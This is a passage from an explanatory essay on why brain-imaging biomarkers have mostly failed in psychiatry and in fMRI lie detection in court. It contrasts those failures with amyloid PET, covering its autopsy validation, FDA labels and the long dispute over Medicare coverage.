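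The likely cause was the software's assumption that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the formula predicts. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling people's group labels and repeating the analysis many times to estimate how large chance clusters can get. For comparisons between two groups, this brought the error rate back to about 5%.

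The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to 3 million analyses and caused alarm, some of it excessive. The team acknowledged in *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) that the original had wrongly implied that a large, unspecified share of the literature was affected. They estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies, or about 2,300, had used the worst setting. Before this work, researchers had mostly checked the software on simulated data because real scans were expensive. A large public collection of scans made it practical to test the software on real data.

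### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even with sound software, researchers have to make many choices with more than one reasonable option, such as how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images, and where a brain region begins and ends.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by giving 70 teams the same scans of 108 people doing a gambling task. Each team had up to 100 days to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

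The teams largely agreed on four of the nine hypotheses. For one, 84% reported a significant result, and for each of the other three, only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. Across all nine, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams found a significant result for every hypothesis using methods that real laboratories use, so a researcher who wanted a significant result could have found a respectable analysis that gave one. Researchers who bet on the outcome in a prediction market expected more significant results than the teams had reported, even when they had analysed the data themselves.

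Taylor and colleagues argue that people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this. Before the teams applied a threshold, most of their brain maps showed similar patterns and differed mainly in strength. The threshold turned those differences into yes-or-no results. This is a fair defence of fMRI for studying the brain, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also found significant agreement when they combined the teams' maps. It is a weaker defence of fMRI as a diagnostic test, because a test also has a threshold, and a patient's result should not depend on which laboratory processed the scan.

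In psychiatry, studies disagreed across many datasets, not just within one. Dean (2017), in *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*, cites a meta-analysis of 59 studies of brain activity in depression during mental and emotional tasks. It found no statistically significant tendency for the abnormalities to appear in the same places across studies.

### Small samples

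Small samples make all these problems worse. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined studies that relate differences in people's brains to differences in their mental abilities or symptoms. In very large datasets, the typical correlation was close to zero, and even the strongest correlations were weak.

If the true correlation is 0.1, researchers need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a single test. If they search 10,000 brain measurements and correct for the number of tests, they need about 2,900 people for the same chance. A study of 25 people will usually miss the correlation, and if it finds one, it will greatly exaggerate its size.

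Other researchers objected that this was too pessimistic. Spisak, Bingel and Wager pointed out in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023) that models combining many brain measurements can need far fewer people than testing each measurement separately. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues showed in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (2024) that better study designs also improve replicability. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet warned in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (2025) that the methods used to estimate how often such findings replicate can be biased.

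These are good reasons not to treat "thousands" as a universal rule. But a result can replicate without being accurate enough to use. Winter's models combined many measurements from about 1,800 people and were still wrong about four times in ten.

Small samples also distort accuracy directly, through the number of people in the test set. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, and researchers test it on people it has never seen:

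| People in the test set | Range that covers about 95% of results | Chance of reporting 70% or better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | 25% |
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 56% to 64% | almost none |

A team that gets a low accuracy by chance may never publish it. If ten teams each test such a model on 20 people, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will report an accuracy of 80% or more, and that paper is the most likely to attract attention.

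Flint and colleagues (2021) showed the same effect with real scans of people with and without depression. They drew many samples of different sizes from a large collection, then trained and tested models on them. Some small samples gave very high accuracy, but a model that used the whole collection did only modestly better than guessing. The test set had to be large for the accuracy estimate to be trustworthy, and adding people only to the training set was not enough.

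### Subtypes that did not hold up

If a diagnosis covers several illnesses, researchers might do better by finding the subtypes first. Drysdale and colleagues (2017) attracted much interest by reporting four subtypes of depression. They started with a very large number of connections between brain regions and selected those most closely related to patients' symptoms. They then found combinations of these connections that tracked the symptoms, and used the combinations to sort patients into groups. The groups also seemed to respond differently to magnetic stimulation of the brain, which would have made them clinically useful.

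Dinga and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure on other patients and also found strong correlations between connections and symptoms. But they found similarly strong correlations after shuffling the data to remove any real link, as long as they selected the connections again after each shuffle. Selecting connections for their relation to the symptoms had made a strong correlation almost inevitable, much as in the studies that Vul's team criticised.

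It was also unclear whether the four groups were real. A clustering algorithm will divide patients into groups whether or not natural groups exist, just as someone can divide a crowd into four by height. Dinga's team found that the evidence for clusters was no stronger than they would expect if patients varied smoothly. This removed the main statistical reason for believing in the four groups, though it doesn't prove that depression has no biological subtypes, or even that Drysdale's patients had none.

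A pattern of brain activity can also reappear in new people without predicting their symptoms. A study of people who went to American emergency departments after traumatic events found groups with different patterns of brain activity. One group reacted strongly to both threats and rewards, and its members seemed to develop worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder later. A Yale-led team tried to replicate this in recent trauma survivors in Israel, according to Technology Networks' *Why Neuroimaging Can't Diagnose Psychiatric Disorders Yet*. In 2023 the team found the groups again but saw no association with later symptoms. The Yale researchers did not conclude that the American data were wrong, and they began working with the original team to combine the datasets.

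### Scanner, movement and medication

Some models learned a real difference between patients and healthy people that had nothing to do with the illness. Suppose hospital A scans 80 patients and 20 healthy people, while hospital B scans 20 patients and 80 healthy people. Images from different scanners often differ in ways that a computer can easily detect. A model that recognises only the scanner can call everyone from hospital A a patient and everyone from hospital B healthy, and it will be right 80% of the time. Testing it on held-out participants from the same two hospitals will not reveal the problem, even though the model would be useless at a third hospital.

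Head movement causes a similar problem. Children and people with some psychiatric disorders tend to move more in the scanner, and even small movements change the apparent strength of connections between brain regions. A model that appears to detect a disorder may therefore be detecting movement. Medication is harder to deal with, since patients usually take drugs that healthy volunteers do not, and some of these drugs may affect the brain. Researchers can study unmedicated patients, but they are often at an early stage of illness or have milder symptoms, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

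The ADHD-200 competition of 2011 showed how easily researchers can overlook a simpler explanation for a model's accuracy. Its organisers released brain scans and basic personal details for hundreds of children and young people from several sites. Teams then had to predict who in a further set had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A team from the University of Alberta got the best score for diagnosis without the brain images, using age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and the site where each person was scanned. The organisers gave the prize to a team that had used the images, because the aim was to advance brain imaging.

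Without the Alberta entry, the best imaging model would have looked like modest evidence that scans can help diagnose ADHD. Its accuracy meant little without a comparison to a model that used only information a clinic already has. Few imaging papers of the time included such a baseline.

### Models that failed in the next trial

Chekroud and colleagues (2024) tested how far predictions carry over when researchers avoid the more obvious mistakes. They used data from several trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which people with schizophrenia would improve. Their models did well on held-back patients from the same trial they were trained on. In other trials, they did little better than guessing, and training on several trials together did not solve the problem.

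These models used clinical information and no brain scans, so the difficulty is not limited to imaging. Each trial recruits patients in its own way, has its own mix of severity and uses its own staff to make the ratings. Patients held back from the same trial share all of these conditions. Testing on them can show whether a model has memorised the noise in individual patients' data, but not whether it depends on conditions specific to that trial. Researchers need external validation to check that, which means testing the finished model, unchanged, on data from people and places not used to build it.

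Brain-imaging researchers have adopted external validation more widely in recent years. Some now also preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to search for an analysis that gives a favorable result, although Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues note that different teams can still plan different analyses. Researchers also no longer have to rely on samples of a few dozen people, because of large consortia such as ENIGMA.

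These changes made the accuracy estimates more realistic, but they could not increase the diagnostic information in a scan. The more realistic estimates, such as those from ENIGMA and Winter's team, were low.

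## Why did brain-scan lie detection fail in the laboratory and in court?

Outside the laboratory, usually only the suspect knows whether he is lying, so nobody can tell how often a lie detector is right. This problem is much older than brain scanning. Researchers can at least check a depression model, though imperfectly, by comparing its results with doctors' diagnoses at another hospital.

### The polygraph

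Early in the twentieth century William Marston, a Harvard psychology student, came to believe that a rise in blood pressure could reveal a lie. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), appeal judges refused to let a murder defendant use Marston's test to show that he was telling the truth, because scientists in the field had not generally accepted the method. The modern polygraph also measures heart rate, breathing and sweating. Most American courts have disapproved of it since *Frye*, according to *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012), but some government agencies, including the FBI, still use it to screen applicants and staff.

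In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council drew on 57 studies and concluded that the polygraph does much better than guessing. The median AUROC in the laboratory datasets was 0.86, but the council thought accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower. The polygraph responds to fear and stress, which honest people can also feel, especially if they know that others think they are guilty.

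The council then worked out what would happen if the government tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It generously assumed that the test had an AUROC of 0.90.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

With the lower threshold, investigators would need to find 8 spies among 1,606 people. With the higher one, they would have a manageable 41 suspects, but 8 spies would pass the test. The higher threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but that accuracy means little when almost everyone is innocent.

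The council pointed out that investigators lacked a more accurate second test for people who failed, and concluded that the government should not rely on the polygraph to screen federal employees. The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

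The council did think that polygraph tests might deter some people from spying and lead others to confess, because those people believe the machine works. This is useful, but it depends on the polygraph's reputation rather than its accuracy, and the belief becomes dangerous when officials share it. Aldrich Ames, who sold American secrets to Moscow for years while working for the CIA, passed two polygraph tests, as Farah and colleagues (2014) recall in *Functional MRI-based lie detection*.

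### Playing cards, rings and watches

The polygraph's main weakness is that it measures signs of fear, which a truthful person may also show. Lying takes place in the brain, so brain scans seemed to offer a way to detect the lying itself.

Daniel Langleben's team at the University of Pennsylvania published one of the first fMRI experiments on lying in 2002. They gave each volunteer two playing cards and told them to admit having one and deny having the other. They then showed the volunteers a series of cards in the scanner and compared brain activity during the lies and the true answers. If the two kinds of answer differ only in whether they are true, any difference in activity should come from lying.

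Andrew Kozel's team used a more lifelike task in 2005. Volunteers "stole" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then denied in the scanner that they had taken either one, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. In experiments like this, researchers usually offered a small bonus, such as fifty dollars, to anyone who escaped detection. Kozel's team reported identifying lies with 86% to 93% accuracy, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010).

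Two companies began selling brain-scan lie detection in 2006. Cephos used Kozel's method and No Lie MRI used Langleben's. No Lie MRI suggested that its scans could help fight insurance fraud, increase trust in political leaders and reduce the risks of dating.

When Farah and colleagues pooled 23 fMRI studies of lying, no region was active in all or nearly all of them. But several areas, mostly in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the insula, were more active during lies than during truthful answers more often than chance would explain. These studies agreed with each other more than studies of depression did, where the meta-analysis cited by Dean found no reliable pattern across 59 studies. The lie-detection results repeated fairly well, but it was harder to establish what they meant.

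In 2016 Langleben's group compared fMRI with the polygraph. Volunteers secretly chose a number and then denied choosing it. Experts who read the brain scans identified the number more often than professional polygraph examiners did. The comparison was fair, but it did not show that either method detected lying, for reasons already evident from an earlier version of the task.

### What else the scans might have detected

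In that earlier experiment, Hakun and colleagues asked people to pick a number between three and eight. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded more strongly to the chosen number than to the others when people denied having picked it. They also did so when people looked at the numbers without answering.

The earlier study had only three participants, but Gamer and colleagues found much the same thing with a banknote and a playing card. Volunteers memorised these items, saw them again in the scanner among other items, and pressed a button each time a picture appeared. Nobody lied, but the memorised items activated the same prefrontal and insula areas that other researchers had linked to lying. A volunteer who lies about a stolen ring also remembers the ring and pays more attention to it than to a watch they did not steal, so the scanner may be detecting memory or attention rather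 than the lie.

Langleben's team and a second group analysed the same set of scans and reported 78% and 88% accuracy at telling individual lies from individual truths. Farah and colleagues point out that true answers in that experiment required a much rarer button press than lies did, so the classifiers may have detected the unusual movement rather than the lying.

Lying also tends to take more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one. Feng, Hung and Hsieh warn in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* that lie detection may therefore be measuring effort rather than deception. If so, an honest witness who struggles to describe something painful or complicated could look like a liar.

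How honest a person usually is may also affect the scan. In one experiment, people could win money by cheating. Those who tended to cheat showed more activity in brain regions involved in self-control, whether they were behaving honestly or dishonestly. Those who tended to be honest did not show this pattern. A detector that relied on these regions might flag the honest answers of people who often lie.

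### Separating lies from selfishness

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a brain-based lie detector was detecting something other than lying. Volunteers played a game with a partner who could not see the payoffs. One option might give the volunteer $10 and the partner $7, while the other did the reverse. The volunteer sent the partner a message about which option would earn the partner more. Volunteers decided for themselves when to lie in the hope of getting the larger sum.

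In a second game with the same payoffs, volunteers could only send messages that stated a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so they could still be selfish but could not lie.

The team trained a classifier on brain scans from the first game and tested it on people left out of the training data. For each person, the classifier compared an image averaged over their lies with one averaged over their truthful messages, and it correctly identified which was which for 26 of 33 people (79%). Nobody lied in the second game, but the same classifier separated selfish from generous choices for 23 of 33 people (70%). In a sample this small, chance could easily account for the difference between 79% and 70%.

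The researchers then tried to remove whatever the two games had in common. A linear classifier multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results. Call the list of weights *b*. Let *C* be another list, which records how closely each voxel's activity follows selfish choices in the second game. The correction subtracts the part of *b* that points in the same direction as *C*:

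corrected weights = *b* − λ × (*C*·*b* ÷ *C*·*C*) × *C*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If *b* and *C* have nothing in common, *C*·*b* is zero and the weights don't change. The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and the team chose it so that the classifier would do no better than chance in the second game.

The results for single choices, measured by AUROC, were as follows:

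| What the classifier had to tell apart | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lies from truthful messages | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Selfish from generous choices, with no lying | 0.554 | about chance |
| Lies from selfish choices without lying | about chance | 0.533 |

Before the correction, the classifier could not distinguish lies from selfish choices made without lying. Afterwards, given one of each, it would pick out the lie only about 53% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the scans contain some information about deception beyond selfishness, but the classifier is far too inaccurate to judge a person. The remaining signal may not be unique to deception either, because Lee and colleagues controlled only for what the two games shared. Only the first game required people to think about whether a message was true, and the classifier may have detected that.

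### Lies on instruction

Lee's volunteers at least decided for themselves when to lie. In most fMRI studies, researchers told volunteers when to lie and counted those answers as lies. The instructions were a convenient reference standard, because the researchers knew exactly which answers were false. But a volunteer who denies taking a ring deceives nobody if the experimenter asked him to deny it. A real liar chooses to lie to someone who does not know the truth, and usually has much more to lose than fifty dollars. A classifier trained on instructed lies may therefore learn to recognise people following an instruction rather than people deceiving someone.

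Some researchers tried to make the lies more realistic. In one of Langleben's experiments, a member of the team secretly told the volunteers to lie, so that they seemed to be deceiving the rest of the team. This probably helped, but the volunteers still knew that someone in charge approved of the lie.

In studies of real investigations, the lies are real, but researchers often don't know which answers were lies. Suppose they use confessions to find out. If a guilty suspect fails a polygraph test and confesses when the examiner presses him, the researchers record a correct detection. But if another guilty suspect passes, nobody presses him, he never confesses, and the researchers don't learn that the test was wrong. The National Research Council warned that studies of real cases are very likely to overestimate accuracy, partly because the test itself can affect how a case turns out.

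In 2009, Kozel's team ran a test that was closer to a real investigation. They began with 36 people and kept the 25 whose lies their method had correctly identified in a first mock crime. Some of these 25 then committed a second mock crime and others did not, but all 25 denied committing it. The method correctly classified all the guilty people as liars, but it also classified 67% of the innocent people as liars.

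Farah and colleagues imagine giving this test to 100 truthful people and one liar. It would flag 68 people, 67 of them wrongly. Even if half of those tested were lying, 40% of the alarms would be false. These error rates come from people on whom the method had already worked once. Cooperative volunteers could also deliberately lower the accuracy of such tests, in one experiment drastically.

An alternative to detecting lies is detecting memories. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, describe tests that check whether a suspect's brain responds differently to details that only the culprit should recognise. These tests are easier to check than lie-detection tests because researchers know what each volunteer has seen. Most use EEG, and in laboratory studies the EEG versions have often correctly classified more than 85% of people.

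However, recognising something does not make a person guilty. Rissman and Murphy give the example of a picture of a gun, which would stand out to anyone among pictures of harmless objects. Even among pictures of other weapons, it might stand out to someone who likes guns, or to an innocent suspect who guesses that the police are interested in it. Investigators also need details that have not leaked, and American polygraph examiners consider this impractical in many cases. Police in Japan nevertheless use this type of question as their main polygraph method, and Japanese courts accept the results.

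### The rules for scientific evidence

American judges use one of two standards to decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Some state courts still follow *Frye* and ask whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. Under *Daubert*, judges consider general acceptance, but they also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether researchers have published it in peer-reviewed journals, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether there are standards for carrying it out.

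*Daubert* is in principle more favourable to a new method, because a good test can be admitted before most scientists accept it. It is also more demanding, because the judge has to examine the evidence as well as the experts' opinion of it.

Lie detection faces a further objection under either standard, because deciding whether a witness is honest is traditionally the jury's job. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), an employment discrimination case in New York, the plaintiff wanted to use a Cephos scan to support a witness. The judge excluded it mainly for this reason and added that the method would also fail the *Frye* test.

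### *United States v. Semrau*

A few weeks later a federal court in Tennessee examined the method in far more detail. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that supplied psychiatrists to nursing homes. The psychiatrists marked one billing code on their records, and his staff billed for one that paid more. Semrau said he had found the codes confusing and had followed advice from the insurer's helpline. The case therefore depended largely on whether he had meant to cheat, which a lie detector might help to answer.

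Semrau's lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos and one of Kozel's collaborators. Laken agreed to test Semrau for free, but acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts began to accept such evidence. Laken and the lawyer wrote the questions without telling the prosecution. In the scanner, a screen told Semrau whether to lie or tell the truth in answer to each question about the charges, so even this test of a real accusation involved lies told on instruction.

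| Scan | Subject of the questions | Laken's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009, first scan | Billing codes | Not deceptive |
| 30 December 2009, second scan | Billing for tests of involuntary movement | Deceptive |
| 12 January 2010 | The same tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Laken suspected that tiredness had affected the second scan. He also argued that when someone claims to be truthful, a "deceptive" result is right only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician testifying for the government, said the 6% claim was incorrect.

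The 6% was a specificity, meaning that only 6% of truthful people would pass at a threshold set at Semrau's score. Suppose that 100 truthful people and 100 liars take the test, and that all the liars fail. 94 of the truthful people also fail, so liars make up 100 of the 194 failures, or 52%. A "deceptive" result is therefore almost worthless as evidence of lying, but it is not evidence of honesty.

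Laken's report described the third result as "100% accurate". In Kozel's 2009 study, the method caught every liar, but there were fewer than 25 of them, and it had already worked on all of them. A test that misses one liar in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in eight.

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing in May 2010. He accepted that researchers had tested the method in the laboratory and published their results. His main objection was that nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. The volunteers in the studies were 18 to 50 years old and risked losing a small bonus, whereas Semrau was 63 and risked prison. Laken also agreed that he knew of no research on lies people had maintained for a long time.

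Pham found no accepted standards for running the test either. None of the studies seemed to have used a best-of-three rule, and he wondered whether a fourth scan would have come out "deceptive" again. Repeated testing is a serious problem when the tester can stop after a pass. A liar with a 20% chance of passing any one scan has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three, if the results are independent.

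Scientists also did not generally accept the method for real cases. Kozel and two colleagues supported admitting this kind of evidence, but they had written in 2008 that fMRI was not ready for real-world lie detection.

Pham also relied on a separate rule that lets judges exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Semrau took no risk by having the test, because the prosecution didn't know about it and his lawyer could have kept quiet about a bad result. Laken could also say only that Semrau had been truthful overall. When the prosecutor asked whether Semrau had told the truth on particular questions, Laken said he did not know.

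The trial judge followed Pham's recommendation. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on almost all the others. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit upheld both the conviction and the exclusion of the scans in September 2012. Judge Jane Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, doubted whether anyone could measure the error rate for real lies, since only Semrau knew whether he had lied. She also observed that a finding that he was generally truthful was consistent with the verdict, because the jury had found him guilty of only a small part of what prosecutors had alleged.

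Neither court permanently ruled out fMRI lie detection. Pham wrote that judges might later admit it without a precise error rate for real cases, if researchers tested it further and came to accept it for use outside the laboratory. That seems fair. Courts admit plenty of evidence without knowing its exact error rate, but here they had almost no information about how the test would perform on a man like Semrau.

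A Maryland court had reached a similar result a month earlier. Gary Smith, who faced a second trial for murder, offered a scan by No Lie MRI to show that he was telling the truth. Judge Eric Johnson applied the *Frye* standard and excluded the scan, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Two of Farah's co-authors, Elizabeth Phelps and Anthony Wagner, were among the experts who disagreed with the company's experts.

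### India

Indian courts were initially much more receptive. Investigators used an EEG method called Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature profiling, which its developers said could show whether a suspect had taken part in a crime or only heard about it. In 2008 a judge in Pune relied partly on this test to convict a woman of poisoning her former fiancé. In 2014 Farah and colleagues wrote that they knew of no peer-reviewed studies of the method.

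In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not force anyone to undergo brain tests, polygraph tests or questioning under drugs, because doing so violates personal liberty and the right not to incriminate oneself. Even if someone agrees to a test, the results are not evidence in themselves, although courts may consider other evidence that the results help investigators find.

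The American judges mostly asked whether the tests were accurate, while the Indian court was mainly concerned with compulsion. Better research might eventually satisfy the American judges, but a more accurate scanner would not answer the Indian court's objection and might well strengthen it.

### From a group to one defendant

Most fMRI studies of lying reported group averages. Of 13 studies published between 2001 and 2008, only three tried to tell truth from lies in individuals, according to the district court's report.

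A group average can be the same whether everyone responds or only a few people do. Suppose that activity in some brain region rises by one unit, on average, when 12 people lie. It might rise by one unit in each of them, or by three units in four of them and not at all in the other eight. A lie detector that used this region might work for everyone in the first case, but it would miss two-thirds of the liars in the second. A court needs to know whether activity in that region rises when the defendant lies, which the group average does not show.

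Defendants may also differ from the volunteers, most of whom were healthy young students. Psychopathy is relatively common among criminals, and Farah and colleagues cite a study of offenders with a related diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, in which many did not show the usual prefrontal response when they lied as instructed. The accuracy measured in students is a poor guide to how well the test works on such people.

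Even a correct result for one defendant might not show what the court needed to know. Laken conceded that his test could show only whether a person believed what he was saying during the scan. Semrau's trial was about what he had intended years before, and someone who had since persuaded himself that he acted honestly might pass the test.

In *Brain Scans as Evidence*, Shen and Jones (2011) expected that brain scans might one day become admissible in new kinds of cases, but thought lie detection was not yet ready.

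### Sentencing and the effect on jurors

Judges admit brain images more readily at sentencing. The usual federal rules of evidence do not apply at that stage, and in death-penalty cases the US Constitution gives defendants a broad right to present anything that might persuade jurors to spare them. Defence lawyers also use the scans for a different purpose, usually to show that the defendant has a damaged or abnormal brain and is therefore less to blame.

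In an Illinois case in 2009, Brian Dugan's lawyers used fMRI scans to support their argument that he was a psychopath who could not easily control his impulse to kill. The judge let an expert explain the scans with diagrams but did not let the jury see the images. The jury sentenced Dugan to death, although a signed form found later suggested that jurors might first have chosen life in prison. The rules for admitting evidence at sentencing are loose, so a judge's decision to admit a scan there is weak evidence that the scan is accurate.

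The Illinois judge may have worried that pictures of a brain would impress jurors too much. In two experiments published in 2008, people seemed to find weak claims more convincing when they came with brain images or neuroscientific language. But in 2011 Schweitzer and colleagues ran a large set of experiments in which mock jurors decided whether a defendant had intended to harm his victim. The images made no difference, though a neurological explanation of the defendant's state of mind influenced the jurors more than a psychological one.

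In another 2011 experiment, this one on lie detection, McCabe, Castel and Rhodes found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when they read that an fMRI scan had shown the defendant to be lying than when they read the same about a polygraph test. The effect disappeared when the case summary included a cross-examination questioning the scan's validity. Together, these results suggest that the expert's claim influences jurors more than the picture does, and that a good cross-examination can do much to counter it. But someone has to know enough to challenge the claim, and at Semrau's hearing it took a statistician to explain what was wrong with the 6%.

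### The case for letting jurors hear it anyway

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argues that courts hold brain-scan lie detection to the wrong standard. Jurors must decide whom to believe, and experiments show that people detect lies barely better than chance. If a judge excludes an imperfect scientific test, jurors fall back on their own judgment, which may be worse. Langleben and Moriarty add that they consider fMRI lie detection to have more experimental support than fingerprint and handwriting comparisons, which courts routinely accept.

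This is a good argument for admitting an imperfect test with a known error rate. Jurors who hear that a test is right about three times in four can give it limited weight. Langleben and Moriarty propose roughly this, with results presented as a probability with error rates, never as a verdict on whether the witness lied. But nobody could have given Semrau's jury an honest accuracy figure, and his expert's report gave it as 100%.

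Langleben and Moriarty therefore call for publicly funded clinical trials with many more participants, and more varied ones, than the laboratory studies had. Smaller experiments have continued. *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a new study suggesting that merely preparing to lie takes a distinct and detectable mental effort. That may well be true, but researchers already had trouble separating effort from deception. A large trial could include older people, offenders and people on medication, but it would still need lies that matter to the people telling them and an independent way to find out which answers were lies.

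## Which biomarkers did reach routine use, and what did they have?

In Alzheimer's disease, a pathologist can independently check whether a scan was right by examining the patient's brain after death for plaques, which are clumps of a protein called amyloid. Burhan, Marlatt and colleagues give this check as the reason researchers could validate imaging markers for Alzheimer's (*Role of Hybrid Brain Imaging in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 2015).

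We cannot tell why brain measurements failed by studying only the failures. Depression scans lacked a good reference standard, but many tests that doctors use every day might lack one too. The three successes below help test such explanations, as does an EEG device that the FDA cleared but a neurology society advised doctors not to use.

### Amyloid PET and the autopsy

Amyloid PET uses a tracer that sticks to plaques, and a trained specialist reads the image as positive or negative. Researchers tested the method by scanning people near the end of their lives and examining their brains after death. *Association of Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography With Subsequent Change in Clinical Management* (Rabinovici, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2019) reports that scans with the three approved tracers had a sensitivity of 88% to 98% and a specificity of 80% to 95% for moderate or frequent plaques.

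Those figures are for the whole brain. *Beta-amyloid imaging with florbetaben* reports lower sensitivity when one tracer was compared with tissue from individual regions, at 77% overall and 57% in the hippocampus. A specialist can miss plaques in one region and still classify the patient correctly, so the lower regional sensitivity matters less than it may seem.

If the scores followed two bell curves, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would need a gap of about *d* = 2.6 between people with and without plaques. The gap in hippocampus volume between depressed and healthy people was *d* = 0.14.

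The FDA approved the tracers only for estimating how much plaque is in the brains of adults whom doctors are evaluating for Alzheimer's and other causes of cognitive impairment. The labels in force in 2023 warned that a positive scan does not establish a diagnosis, and that nobody had shown the scans could predict dementia or track a patient's response to treatment.

The warning about positive scans exists because many healthy people also have plaques. Autopsy studies suggest that about a third of older people with normal cognition have as much amyloid as people with Alzheimer's. Suppose that a patient has a 50% chance of having Alzheimer's, that the scan is 90% sensitive and 90% specific for plaques, and that a third of patients whose symptoms have another cause also have plaques. A positive scan then raises the chance of Alzheimer's to only about 71%, while a negative scan lowers it to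 about 14%, so the scan is much better at ruling Alzheimer's out than at confirming it.

### Ten years of argument over Medicare

FDA approval let doctors order the scan, but most patients who might want one were old enough for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, which had to decide whether to pay. In January 2013 Medicare's expert advisers rated their confidence that the scans improved patients' health at 2.17 on a scale of 1 to 5, according to Alzforum's *Not So Fast*. One adviser said, "I'm afraid this test is going to be equated with a diagnosis of AD".

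That September the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, ruled in *Beta Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography in Dementia and Neurodegenerative Disease* that the evidence was insufficient. It would pay for one scan per patient, and only within approved studies testing whether the scans improved health. The agency noted that doctors diagnosing Alzheimer's without the scan identified only about 71% to 87% of the cases confirmed at autopsy. But it wanted evidence that a more accurate diagnosis would help the patient, and no treatment could then slow the disease.

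Patients with unexplained cognitive problems sued CMS. In 2016 a federal court told the agency to explain why it already paid for an older PET scan, which measures the brain's use of glucose, for some similar patients. CMS replied in *Reconciling National Coverage Determinations on Positron Emission Tomography (PET) Neuroimaging for Dementia* (2018). It accepted that PET could detect amyloid reliably, but was unsure what a positive result meant for a particular patient. A doctor can take a biopsy after a suspicious chest scan, but no similar follow-up test was available after a positive amyloid scan. The agency also admitted that in 2004 it had found no direct, high-quality evidence that the older scan was useful in dementia either. It had relied on related studies and expert agreement, so the patients' complaint about inconsistency had some merit.

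The IDEAS study was designed to supply the missing evidence. Dementia specialists across the United States wrote down a diagnosis and treatment plan for each patient, ordered an amyloid scan, and recorded the care they were providing about 90 days later. Rabinovici and colleagues analysed 11,409 patients. The doctors changed drugs or counselling for 60.2% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 63.5% of those with dementia, about twice the researchers' 30% target. They also dropped a diagnosis of Alzheimer's in 25.1% of all patients and added one in 10.5%.

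These are large numbers, but the study had no control group, and doctors often adjust a patient's drugs over three months without any scan. The study also enrolled only patients whose doctors already expected the scan to affect their care. The changes in diagnosis are more convincing, because so many specialists would probably not have abandoned a diagnosis of Alzheimer's within three months without learning something new.

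A change in treatment also does not necessarily improve a patient's health. The second part of the study, *Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography and Subsequent Health Care Use among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Rabinovici, Carrillo and colleagues, 2023), compared 12,684 scanned patients with the same number of similar patients who had not been scanned. Over a year, 24.0% of the scanned patients were admitted to hospital, against 25.1% of the others, and 44.8% of each group visited an emergency department. The researchers had hoped for a relative reduction of at least 10%. Hospital visits are a crude measure of what a family gains from a correct diagnosis, but they were the main health outcome the researchers had chosen.

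New drugs ended the dispute. In a 2022 trial of lecanemab, which removes amyloid, patients' scores on a dementia scale worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. The benefit was modest, and 2.8% of the treated patients had brain swelling that caused symptoms. A patient without plaques would run that risk without benefit. In early trials of another drug, solanezumab, PET showed no amyloid in roughly a quarter of participants.

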